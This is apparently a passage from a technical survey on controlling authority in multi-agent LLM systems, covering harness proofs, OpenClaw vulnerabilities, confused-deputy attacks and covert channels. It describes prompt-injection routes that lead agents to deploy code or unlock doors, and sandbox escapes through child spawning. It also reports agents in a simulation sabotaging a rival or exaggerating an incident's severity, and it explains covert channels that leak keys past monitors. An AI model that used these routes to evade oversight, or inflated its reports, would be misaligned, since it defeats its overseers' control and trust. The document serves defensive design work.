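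Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of individual checks and argue informally that the checks work together, but they have no theorem about a whole session. One gap concerns the tools that agents write. L3M refuses many dangerous constructions before it loads a tool, but nobody has proved that a malicious Lean program cannot affect the machine during loading.

An agent that works on L3M's own source code could also weaken a theorem by rewriting it. The build stops if a change makes a theorem false, but not if the change rewrites the theorem itself. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent control the specification.

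### What the restrictions cost

The evaluation used 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a computing environment and an instruction, then tests the result. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5 and attempted each task three times.

| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |
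| L3M without a shell or self-written tools | 24.3% |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that L3M can do about two thirds of the shell's work without a shell. Counted by successful attempts, the share is closer to half (18 against 34). They attribute the gap between L3M and Claude Code to an untuned harness. Claude Code's shell could also reach the network, unlike L3M's sandboxed shell.

In another comparison, a second model reviewed every shell call before it ran. With this review, each attempt used roughly 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens, while the share of tasks solved changed by no more than two percentage points. The two models failed to agree on 2.4% of the reviewed calls, which a human would normally decide.

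These runs measured what agents lose when they are denied a shell, which is a choice about the initial grant of authority. None of them compared spawning with and without the subset rule. A company could keep L3M's spawn check and still give its agents a sandboxed shell.

### Proofs for an operating-system kernel

The seL4 microkernel is a small operating-system core that manages memory, running programs and the messages between them. It controls access with capabilities, and its developers have proved theorems about how authority spreads. These theorems are about ordinary programs, but they hold whatever the programs do, so they would also apply to a program that runs a language model.

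In *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel* (2008), Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone gave the first of these proofs, for an abstract model of the kernel. They modified the take-grant rules to match the kernel, dropping the take rule and requiring a program to hold a "create" right over unused memory before it could create anything. They then grouped everything connected by "grant" rights, in either direction, into subsystems, which are much like take-grant islands. Using the proof checker Isabelle/HOL, they proved that a subsystem can never gain more rights over an existing object than its members already had between them, however many new objects it creates.

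The proof requires that no capability refer to an object that does not exist and that new objects never overlap old ones in memory. Pen-and-paper proofs usually leave such conditions unstated, but a system that breaks them can leak rights. For example, if a harness gave a new agent the name of a finished one, any old rights over that name would apply to the new agent.

Elkaduwe and colleagues also describe how to set up two isolated subsystems, much as an orchestrator can isolate a coder by giving up its rights over the coder. A resource manager creates both subsystems, gives each some memory and a way to send data to the other, then deletes its capabilities over them and exits. After that, neither subsystem can gain any rights over the other's memory.

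This model was not yet connected to the kernel's code. Connecting them was hard because a single kernel call can combine several take-grant steps, and capabilities may move or disappear partway through. After two failed attempts, the developers switched to comparing the kernel's state with a fixed policy, as described in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011). The policy gives every object a label, such as "router", and lists the rights that each label may have over the others.

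They proved two properties, authority confinement and integrity, and an earlier proof about the kernel extends both to its C code. Authority confinement means that if the recorded rights lie within the policy before a kernel call, they still do afterwards. Integrity means that a call changes only what the policy allows the calling program to change. The proof scripts are 10,500 lines long and took about ten person-months.

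Both theorems require a policy that gives the running component full control over no component with a different label. The policy must also treat components that can pass capabilities to each other as having full control over each other, so in practice those components need to share a label. If an orchestrator can still pass rights to its coder, the theorems can separate the two from other teams but not from each other. L3M's spawn theorem limits the coder separately, but it depends on far more unproved software.

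Some components have to be powerful enough to break the bound. In Sewell and colleagues' example, a device connects a terminal to one of two networks, which must never exchange information. A large, untrusted copy of Linux routes the traffic. A small manager with access to both networks shuts that copy down and starts a fresh one whenever the user switches networks. The theorems limit the router but not the manager, whose code the designers must verify separately. A team of agents could use the same arrangement, but the manager should be ordinary code in the harness, because nobody can verify a language model this way.

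Integrity concerns only what a program can change, not what it can learn. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues later proved a theorem about how information flows through seL4, assuming that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code are correct. The proof does not cover covert channels.

### Four failures in OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues examined OpenClaw, which had no comparable proofs. They defined three invariants, meaning conditions that should hold throughout a run:

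- An agent may stop another only if it holds the right to do so and is either the other's parent or the first agent in the tree.
- A child has access only to the memory that its memory mode allows, which may be all, part or none of its parent's.
- A child uses only the tools that its role permits.

They then demonstrated four kinds of failure on a largely default installation, with command-line access turned on, and proposed a defence against each.

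| Failure | What the demonstration showed | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted memory | A subagent created to tell history jokes followed a rule that the user had given only to its parent | Copy only the parts of memory that the child's role may see |
| Unrestricted tools | A subagent ran a disguised program that its task did not require | Fix each child's tools at the spawn and check every call |
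| Outdated state | One agent recorded a file as safe while another was changing it | Keep a shared log of changes and consult it before acting |
| Stopping a sibling | A subagent that reported prices stopped another that was tracking them | Let only the parent or the first agent stop a child |

The attacks also worked with five other models, from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Cai and colleagues conclude that the framework is the cause, not any particular model. The demonstrations support this for tools and for stopping siblings, where OpenClaw lacked a check. The researchers don't report how often the attacks succeed. The outdated file is a familiar problem for any two programs that share a file, with or without spawning.

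According to OSV's security record *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (March 2026), a sandboxed OpenClaw subagent with few rights could stop or redirect a sibling with more rights. This supports the finding about siblings.

Two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, avoided some of these failures. Their subagents exist for only one task and start from a short description of their role instead of the parent's full memory. Neither framework tied a subagent's tools to its role. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results mainly to features that the two frameworks lack but may add in future versions.

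The researchers explain how each defence would stop the matching attack but do not report testing an implementation. The tool check is the most convincing, because it only needs to look up a record. The memory filter depends on correct labels, and malicious text can appear on the same web page as facts the child needs. The shared log has a further weakness if it relies on the child's model to consult it. Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the framework itself refuses to save a result based on outdated information.

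### Memory that no access matrix records

An access matrix does not record what an agent has read. If the orchestrator has read a database password and then forks itself to create a tester, the tester gets the password in the copied conversation, even if the harness gives it no right to the database.

L3M has the same limitation. A fork in L3M inherits the conversation up to a chosen point and receives a grant no wider than the original agent's. L3M's theorems about grants hold whatever that conversation contains. But Eisenach and colleagues state that limiting an agent's authority does not keep secrets, since an agent that can read a key can copy it into any file it is allowed to publish.

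Instructions also pass from parent to child. If the first agent's memory contains malicious text and every spawn copies the whole memory, every descendant receives the text. Cai and colleagues derive this by the same parent-to-child reasoning as the root ceiling, but here the guaranteed result is harmful. Narrower grants reduce the damage each descendant can do, but they do not remove the text.

A copied memory also goes out of date. If the user finds the malicious text and deletes it from the orchestrator's memory, existing children keep their copies. They also miss new legitimate instructions. Suppose the user tells the orchestrator, after it has spawned the coder, that nobody should touch the customer database. The coder does not receive the message, and it can keep using the database if its right to do so is still in the matrix. Removing that right is more reliable than passing on the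 instruction, because the harness will refuse the coder's next attempt whatever the coder has read.

The harness's own records can be wrong too. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, found that Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success and deleted the task from its table while the process kept running. The study also found no policy governing these tools' memory.

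A child can learn something from a spawn even if the harness does not copy the conversation. GitLab's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* (2026) describes a flaw in which OpenClaw could put the workspace's real location on the host machine into a child's prompt, although the parent was in a sandbox. Knowing the location does not give the child permission to open it, but the sandbox should have hidden it.

### Rights that come from a role

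In Cai and colleagues' model, a child's role determines its tools, regardless of the parent's tools. Suppose a company defines a "releaser" role with the right to deploy, and a read-only tester may spawn agents in any role. The tester can then create a releaser that can deploy, even though the tester cannot. If the orchestrator also lacks the right to deploy, this breaks the root ceiling. It does not violate the invariant on tools, because the releaser uses only what its role permits.

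GitLab's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw that let a sandboxed agent spawn a child outside the sandbox by using another agent's configuration in which the sandbox was turned off. OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. OpenClaw now rejects a spawn if the parent is in a sandbox and the child would not be, according to GCVE's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026).

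One day after the first advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026) described a similar vulnerability in another way of starting a child, which used a separate runtime and could bypass the rule that children inherit the sandbox. One overlooked route like this is enough for a child to exceed the root ceiling.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, combines roles with partial inheritance. *Harness Engineering* reports that OpenCode's child agents inherit only the parent's prohibitions. A child may therefore be able to take actions without asking that its parent may take only with a human's approval. In the configuration that *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined, the two main roles had to ask before using the built-in file reader on `.env` files, which often contain passwords, but the role for read-only exploration could read them without asking.

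A rule like the one in *Mandato*, which forbids a child agent to do without approval what its parent needs approval for, would close this gap. But it would achieve little by itself, because all the OpenCode roles in the comparison could run shell commands, and a shell command can usually read the same file.

The three tools in *Ring-0 by Default* behaved more predictably. In all 45 runs, across nine combinations of tool and permission mode, a child could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. For that one permission, the tools obeyed the subset rule but did not reduce the damage a compromised child could do.

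Some companies will want a child to have a right that its parent lacks, like the coder with access to the password vault. Such a design can still have a ceiling, provided that the roles are fixed and the harness restricts which roles can create which. The ceiling for a role is the set of all rights held by that role and by every role it can create, directly or through others:

| Role | Its own rights | Roles it can create | Ceiling |
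|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | read, write | coder, tester | read, write, deploy |
| Coder | read, write | none | read, write |
| Tester | read | releaser | read, deploy |
| Releaser | deploy | none | deploy |

A program can find these ceilings by following the arrows in the creation graph, even if the graph has cycles. The calculation shows that an orchestrator without the "deploy" right can start a tree in which another agent has it. If the agents later pass rights to one another, the orchestrator's ceiling still holds for the whole tree, as long as nobody outside the tree gives them more. But if every agent may spawn every role, each ceiling contains all the rights in the company's configuration.

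L3M is stricter because a role can only remove rights from the parent's grant, so a releaser spawned by a tester could not deploy. The registry that Cai and colleagues propose is less clear on this point. It gives each child exactly the tools of its role, but it also bars a parent from handing out tools it does not hold. Both rules can hold only if the registry blocks the creation of any child whose role exceeds its parent's rights. Their soundness theorem proves that children stay within their roles, but not that they stay within the root agent's authority.

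## Acting through other agents and combining permitted actions

A tester that cannot spawn an agent with the right to deploy may still be able to message one that already exists. If that agent deploys whenever a colleague asks, the tester can get code to customers even though no right has been added to any cell of the matrix. Security researchers call the deploying agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that misuses its rights on someone else's behalf.

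### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a lightly altered true story from about 1977. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file in that directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output. One user chose BILL, the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user didn't have permission to change BILL, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

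The compiler's code had been correct until Tymshare gave it the extra permission. It then had authority from both its user and its own licence, but no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Checking file names would not have helped much, because some users had good reasons to send output to SYSX, and BILL was not the only sensitive file there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

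Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. The compiler holds one token for STAT, and the user supplies another for the debugging file. A user without a token for BILL cannot supply one. The compiler shows which authority it is using by choosing a token.

### A tester asks for a deployment

Suppose another team runs a deployment agent, outside the orchestrator's tree, that accepts requests from any agent in the company.

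| | Repository | Deployment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | read | message |
| Deployment agent | read, deploy | |

A malicious test file contains an instruction to report an urgent fix and ask for a release. The tester sends that message to the deployment agent, which deploys. The harness checks both actions, and each agent has the rights it needs. The matrix does not change. The subset rule still holds, and would hold even if no agent in the tester's tree had ever had "deploy". The root ceiling limits the rights inside a tree, but not what agents in the tree can get outside agents to do.

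*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates such an attack on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework for teams of agents. A malicious search agent had no access to the door-unlocking tool, so it asked the smart-lock agent to use it. An attacker could also get an honest search agent to make this request by planting it in a web page.

Separating duties is a common way to keep malicious text away from an agent with dangerous tools. One agent reads web pages, another reviews the findings, and only a third can take consequential actions. But as *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) points out, this can create a confused deputy, because the reading agent may summarize the malicious text and forward it to the privileged one. A harness can limit what gets through by, for example, letting a testing agent send only a build number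 and a "pass" or "fail". The tester then has no way to describe an emergency, whether real or invented.

### How intermediaries widen or narrow authority

The tester's authority depends on its right to send messages and on how the deployment agent responds to them. If the deployment agent were a short program that released only builds a human had approved, the tester's message would have no effect without that approval. An analysis based only on rights would miss this difference, as Miller and Shapiro complained.

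Their main example is a "caretaker", a small forwarding program that goes back to Redell's 1974 work. Alice wants to let Bob use Carol temporarily. She gives Bob a capability for the caretaker, which forwards his messages to Carol, and keeps a switch that cuts the caretaker's link to Carol. When Alice uses the switch, Bob loses his authority over Carol, although his own permissions have not changed. A security officer who listed everyone with permission to use Carol would have missed Bob even while he was using her.

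Other intermediaries can pass on only certain messages, or only data. A company can therefore reduce the tester's authority by putting ordinary code between the tester and the deployment agent.

Ordinary code can also extend authority. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) simulated a queue in which two agents each had a security incident to resolve before a deadline. Both needed the same escalation slot, which the queue gave to the more severe incident, and their instructions could reward them for outperforming each other. Some agents interfered directly with the other's incident. A monitor that enforced each agent's assignment and a language model acting as a judge each blocked all such attempts. The share of runs in which the other agent missed a deadline it could have met fell from over a third to at most 1 in 40. But neither defence could detect an agent that exaggerated the severity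 of its own incident. That agent changed only its own record, and the queue then took the slot from the other agent. To stop this, the harness would have to compare the reported severity with independent evidence.

A language model is harder to rely on as an intermediary. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organizations, where it means the range of instructions people carry out without thinking critically about them. They argue that current models comply with anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so in a long chain of delegation each agent may pass a harmful request along. They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a human about them.

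The harness can instead check the details of the deputy's action. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. By default, all three limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks whether the values in a call, such as an account number, are authorized. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain let a compromised agent redirect payouts to an attacker's account.

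Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's list. It also blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized attempts by a model that could adapt after each block. These tests mainly check for programming mistakes, and they exposed one in an earlier version, which had approved a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number". With a fixed list, an agent cannot pay a new supplier until a human adds the account. The list also does not show who requested a payment, so a deputy could still make an approved payment for someone with no right to request it.

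### Using only rights that both parties hold

A more general defence is to allow a request only if both the requester and the deputy have the right to take the action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses a resource for a user who has no permission to use it. In its example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent can read the personnel database for administrative work but the employee cannot, so the agent should refuse. Likewise, the tester's request fails because it has no "deploy" right. Tallam's check against everyone in the chain of delegation applies the same principle.

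However, the intersection blocks too much. People often use a deputy because they lack a right themselves. The company may want to let testers trigger the release of approved builds without giving them general permission to deploy, but the intersection rules this out. It would also have stopped Tymshare's compiler from writing its statistics, since users had no right to change STAT.

The intersection can also block too little. The orchestrator in the running example does hold "deploy", so if it reads a malicious email and passes on its request, the intersection allows the release.

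### Proof-of-Continuity

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, proposes attaching authority to the job instead of the agent. Whoever starts a job selects some of the things they are entitled to bring about. This selection, C₀, is the job's origin context. Every later step *i* has its own context C*ᵢ* and must prove that it follows from the step before. It may also keep or drop authority but never add any:

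C*ᵢ*₊₁ ⊆ C*ᵢ*.

The induction used for the root ceiling also shows that every later context lies within C₀. Gallo calls this origin-bounded authority. A deployment agent that handles ten requests works with ten separate contexts, and its own rights do not become part of any of them.

The origin context contains what the requester may cause, which can include things the requester may not do directly. For example, a customer of an online shop can cause a payment without having any rights over the bank's systems. The company could likewise let the tester cause the release of an approved build. The harness must then translate "release build 214" into the exact deployment command. Gallo takes such translations as given, so an overly broad translation would let the tester do too much without breaking the model's rules.

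Gallo uses this idea to separate three cases that a check of the deputy's rights alone would treat the same way:

| Action | Gallo's classification | Intersection of rights | Proof-of-Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compiler writes to STAT | The deputy's own work | Refuses | Allows |
| A payment service moves money for a customer's purchase | Legitimate delegation | Refuses | Allows |
| The compiler overwrites BILL at a user's request | Confused deputy | Refuses | Refuses |

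Gallo proves that no system can have all of the following properties:

- It decides from the rights an agent holds, regardless of what caused the action.
- Agents can hold rights of their own alongside those that come with a request.
- No confused deputy can occur.

Suppose the deployment agent has its own "deploy" right for nightly releases. A check based only on the agent's rights must give the same answer whether the schedule or the tester's message led to the deployment, so if it allows the nightly release, it also allows the tester's. Gallo gives up the first property, so the check has to take the cause into account.

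Another theorem in the paper is that no valid execution contains a confused deputy. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an execution that contains one doesn't count as valid. Gallo leaves the difficult part, establishing what caused each action, to the system that implements the model.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets a related requirement that cryptographic evidence connect the authority at every step to a grant by a human. This exposes a request with a missing or forged origin, but the evidence must also cover the limits of the task. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a malicious payment request, which the agent forwards to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. If the record shows only that the job came from this user, who may well be entitled to make payments,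 the payment looks legitimate. An origin context that permits only reading invoices blocks it. The same context would also stop the agent from cancelling a duplicate payment it noticed, unless the user started a new job.

### Requests in ordinary language

In Tymshare's compiler, separate pieces of code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could have labelled each write with its cause. But a language model's actions can depend on anything in its context. Suppose the tester writes, "Build 214 passes all tests, and customers are reporting login failures." The message contains no request, but the deployment agent, whose standing instructions are to keep the service running, releases build 214. The wording doesn't determine whether the release counts as the agent's own work or as the result of the message. Gallo acknowledges that a manipulated agent might treat an action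 caused by a request as its own.

Gallo's refined definition of a confused deputy applies only when the request designates the target, as when the user named BILL. It doesn't cover a vague request like "Get the login fix to customers", which names no repository and leaves the deployment agent to choose one. A harness should therefore use the paper's broader condition, under which no request may cause any action outside its origin context, whoever picks the target.

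The model also can't be allowed to infer from a message what its sender is entitled to cause, because malicious text could influence the answer. Mellafe Zuvic calls such a design circular and requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly.

The distinction can still work if the harness makes it. The harness could start a new agent for every request, give it only that request's origin context, and treat everything the agent does as caused by that request. A separate agent would handle the nightly releases and never read messages from other teams. The wording of a request could then affect which permitted actions an agent takes, but could not give it new ones. The request agents must not share notes with the nightly agent, or a message could reach it indirectly.

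Under this arrangement, the nightly agent can't respond to a tester's warning that a build is broken. The arrangement also rules out an agent that weighs requests from several teams before acting. Gallo's model covers only simple chains and leaves merging jobs for later work. A merged job could safely use the intersection of the origin contexts, but it might then be allowed to do almost nothing. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforced capabilities throughout a chain of delegation, and they describe combining capabilities with tasks stated in ordinary language as unexplored.

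### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Agents can also produce a forbidden result without any of them acting as a deputy, if each contributes a permitted part. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models this with a hypergraph. An ordinary graph can express that one ability leads to another. A rule in a hypergraph can require several abilities at once before it adds a new one. (Spera calls these abilities "capabilities", but they have nothing to do with unforgeable tokens.)

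Suppose the coder can write code and the tester can mark builds as passed. The company's release system automatically deploys any build with a pass mark. The forbidden result is that untested code reaches customers, and there is only one rule:

{write code, mark as passed} → untested code reaches customers.

The closure of a set, written cl, is everything obtainable from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. The coder's closure is just {write code} and the tester's is {mark as passed}, so each agent is safe alone. But

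cl({write code, mark as passed}) = {write code, mark as passed, untested code reaches customers}.

A company that checks each agent separately will approve both and miss the danger of combining their abilities. This could not happen if every rule required only one ability, because the pair could then reach only what one or the other could already reach alone.

Dividing the work between the coder and tester in this example is a standard separation of duties, which prevents either agent from releasing untested code alone. It works only if they don't cooperate, and one malicious file in the repository could influence both. The company can make the pair safe by adding a third condition to the rule, such as human approval, but requiring human approval also rules out fully automatic releases, including the harmless ones.

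Franco and Gershenson reached Spera's conclusion in a different model, and Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. To find out how common rules with several requirements are, Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two benchmarks; 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, like combining flight and hotel prices, so the figure does not measure how often teams of agents are dangerous.

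Checking a given team is fast. Computing the closure takes time proportional to *n* + *mk*, where *n* is the number of abilities, *m* is the number of rules, and *k* is the most abilities any rule requires. For 1,000 abilities and 5,000 rules that each require up to three abilities, that is on the order of 16,000 steps.

Spera also claims that deciding whether a set of abilities is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would make it as hard as the NP-complete problems. A minimal unsafe set is unsafe but becomes safe if it loses any one ability. The claim appears to be mistaken, because a program can check a set by computing its closure and then the closure with each ability left out in turn. For a set of ten abilities, this takes 11 fast calculations.

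Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take far longer, because there may be so many. If a forbidden result requires 20 steps and either of two tools can perform each step, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets. Spera suggests preparing such a list in advance and comparing every new team with it, but computing the closure for each new team is simpler.

Writing the rules is the harder task, since the check will miss any dangerous combination that nobody has thought of. The check also assumes that the agents cooperate fully, so it may reject teams whose members would never combine their abilities dangerously.

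### Authorization across a whole workflow

In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam argues that a system must authorize the workflow as a whole as well as each access. One example is an analyst who asks about liabilities that could change a company's valuation. An orchestrator divides up the request, a retrieval agent collects documents, and a synthesis agent writes the summary. One relevant memo is in a committee's restricted workspace, which the retrieval agent may not open. Tallam identifies three sub-problems:

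| Sub-problem | Question in the example |
|---|---|
| Transitive delegation | Whose authority does the retrieval agent use when it works for the orchestrator, which works for the analyst? |
| Aggregation inference | May the analyst see what the documents reveal in combination? |
| Temporal validity | What happens if the analyst loses access while the agents are working? |

For delegation, Tallam makes the analyst's permission necessary but not sufficient for every access, which has the same effect as intersecting rights. The summary will therefore omit the memo, and Tallam warns against presenting the summary as complete.

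There is no general solution to aggregation inference, in which an agent combines data it is permitted to use and infers something it is not permitted to know. The synthesis agent is a neural network, so nobody can specify in advance what it will infer, and the agents may discover new sources as they work. Tallam cites an attack that split harmful office tasks into harmless-looking parts and succeeded 71% of the time across 14 scenarios. The system can record which sources contributed to each result and forbid certain combinations. This works much like separating duties, since no agent may join the two datasets. It blocks the forbidden inference, but it also blocks any legitimate summary that needs both datasets.

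*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that supports checking combinations of actions. In 22 of 60 runs, an agent broke a rule about what the user had consented to share, although every individual action was permitted. A guard that checked whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that took the combination into account prevented all the violations.

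Temporal validity depends on when the system checks permissions. If it checks only at the start, agents may read documents after the analyst has lost access. Checking at every access prevents this but may stop the job halfway. Checking just before delivery keeps the result from an analyst who has lost access, but the agents may have done the work for nothing.

Tokens that expire after a fixed time are a weak safeguard for fast agents. An agent that makes ten calls a second could make 600 more calls after its permission ends if the token remains valid for another minute. A limit of 20 calls per token would cap the number of calls regardless of the agent's speed.

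Tallam also reports a failure on a company's production platform that involved no attacker. When the platform failed to connect a user's session to a particular workspace, it silently switched to the user's wider, company-level access. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail instead.

### Violations that no single run reveals

Some forbidden combinations cannot be detected by examining any one workflow. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Thursday and has an appointment on Wednesday. The assistant offers Tuesday if the appointment is an ordinary meeting and Thursday if it is a confidential job interview. Both offers are permitted, but the choice between them depends on why the user is busy.

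The violation appears only when someone compares the two cases. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect no violations of this kind. A well-behaved assistant could have produced either run by itself, so flagging one would be a false alarm. Nine language models used as judges almost always approved the individual actions in such a case, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. Real assistants also vary their answers at random, so a monitor would need many runs to tell a leak from chance.

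Separating duties can remove the need for this comparison. Ordinary code reduces the calendar to free and busy times, and the scheduling agent sees nothing else. If the agent has no other way to learn why a time is busy, its offers can't depend on the reason. But it also can't suggest moving an unimportant meeting to make room for an urgent one.

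## Covert channels and the limits of confinement

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from passing on the data it works with. An access matrix records who may open a file, but it does not control what a program with access reveals afterwards. For example, a scheduling assistant may be allowed to offer a Thursday meeting, but its choice of day can reveal something its user wants to keep private.

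### The service, its owner and the bill

In Lampson's example, a customer gives confidential data to a service, which is a program that somebody else owns. The owner needs a copy of the bill, but the customer wants to be sure that the service can't send the owner any of the data. A company has the same problem if it hires a vendor's agent to analyse its accounts and pays by usage.

Leaks are harder to deal with than bad work because they usually leave no sign. If the service gives wrong answers, the customer can use them as evidence when asking for compensation.

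Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. The last column adds examples for agents.

| Kind of channel | Lampson's examples | Examples for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the owner reads later | A shared folder, or memory that lasts between sessions |
| Legitimate | The bill | A bill for tokens used, or the final message to a parent |
| Covert | The service's effect on the computer's speed | The time an agent takes to reply |

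The bill shows how a legitimate channel can carry extra information. If the service may charge any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, the amount can carry 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. With four standard prices, the amount can carry only two bits. A single fixed price carries no information, but the owner then cannot charge more for a bigger job.

### Rules for confining a program

The simplest way to confine a program is to forbid it to call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak data. His alternative, the transitivity rule, lets a confined program call others, but the customer must also confine any programs he or she does not trust. A confined program must also keep no data between calls.

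For agents, the transitivity rule applies to spawning. If the coder must not reach the internet, its helper and any agent the helper starts must not reach it either. The subset rule ensures this wherever the harness records internet access as a right. OpenClaw broke the transitivity rule when it let a sandboxed agent start a child outside the sandbox.

The customer has to trust any program that nobody can confine, such as the operating system. An agent's user usually also has to trust the company that runs the model, since that company receives everything the agent reads.

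To block the remaining channels, Lampson proposed "masking", in which the customer decides what the service puts into them. The customer even writes the bill, though the service can refuse the job if the price is wrong, as suppliers do with purchase orders. For covert channels, the operating system has to make the program's visible behaviour match the customer's specification, for instance by slowing the program down. A harness could similarly release every answer after exactly ten minutes, but a one-minute job would then take ten.

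A designer can block only the channels that somebody has found. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all, even in a moderately complex system. Security measures can also create channels. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) gives the example of an error message that denies access to a file. Similarly, if a whole session shares one limit on running agents, a refused spawn reveals that other agents are busy. Separate limits for each agent would remove this channel but leave some capacity idle.

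Reliability can also conflict with confinement. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a payroll system in which an ordinary program sends a confidential one a request to pay an employee, then resets the record of hours worked. If the confidential program confirms receipt, the timing of its reply can carry information. If it sends no confirmation, a request may get lost and the ordinary program may reset the hours before the employee is paid.

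### How much a channel can carry

When designers can't remove a channel, they can try to reduce its capacity, which is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a sender chooses signal *x* with probability *p*(*x*), the receiver's initial uncertainty about the signal is

H(X) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

For a fair choice between two signals, this is one bit. After observing the output Y, the receiver still has some uncertainty, written H(X | Y), if the channel is noisy. The information that got through is the difference,

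I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The capacity of the channel is the largest value of I(X; Y) over all the ways the sender could choose its signals. Noise reduces capacity but need not stop the sender, who can use an error-correcting code. Lampson noted that even a tiny effect on a computer's speed can carry a message reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

Millen calculates the capacity of a simple machine that stores one bit, which flips whenever any user sends an input. Suppose the coder tries to signal to the tester through this machine while a third agent also uses it. If *q* is the probability that the third agent flips the bit an even number of times between the tester's readings, the capacity is

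C = 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits per reading. If the third agent never uses the machine, *q* is 1 and the capacity is one bit. At *q* = 0.9 it is about 0.53 bits, and at *q* = 0.5 it is zero, because the tester can't tell who flipped the bit. This protection disappears if the tester learns what the third agent did, so a designer can't rely on noise from an agent that might cooperate with the other two.

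A stricter condition, non-interference, requires that deleting all the coder's inputs never changes what the tester sees. Millen proves that if this condition holds and the coder's inputs are independent of everyone else's, no information passes from the coder to the tester. The condition can be stricter than necessary, since the one-bit machine violates it even at *q* = 0.5, when no information passes.

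Reducing a channel's capacity often slows the system for legitimate users. The Orange Book's *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of a US Defense Department standard for secure computers, therefore gives rough limits on capacity instead of requiring designers to remove every channel. Unlike Lampson, it counts storage channels as covert. The table shows how long a channel would take to carry three kinds of secret at the rates in the guideline.

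| Rate | Guideline | One yes-or-no fact | 128-bit key | 1-megabyte document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Higher rates are too high for a secure system | 0.01 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 22 hours |
| 1 bit per second | Lower rates are acceptable in most settings | 1 second | About 2 minutes | 93 days |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | Systems should be able to audit faster channels where possible | 10 seconds | 21 minutes | 2.5 years |

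A limit of one bit per second protects a long document considerably, but does little for a key and almost nothing for a yes-or-no fact. Moskowitz and Kang show that even a capacity of zero does not guarantee security. In their example, the first bit takes one tick of a clock to send, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2^*n* − 1 ticks, so the average rate falls towards zero and the channel's capacity is zero. It can still deliver a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks.

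Another of their channels delivers 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, because capacity describes the rate over unlimited time. If those 100 bits were part of a 128-bit key, an attacker would have only about 268 million (2^28) possible keys left to try. Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion", which considers a message's length and how accurately it arrives, among other things. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* likewise distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those that only a sustained, fast leak can compromise.

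### When a channel can carry a right

Some rights are just information. Suppose the coder has a 128-bit key that opens the customer database for anyone who presents it. The tester has no right to the database, and the harness blocks all messages between the two agents, but they can still communicate through a covert channel at one bit per second. After about two minutes, the tester has the key and can open the database. The access matrix has not changed, and the database service accepts the key because it is valid.

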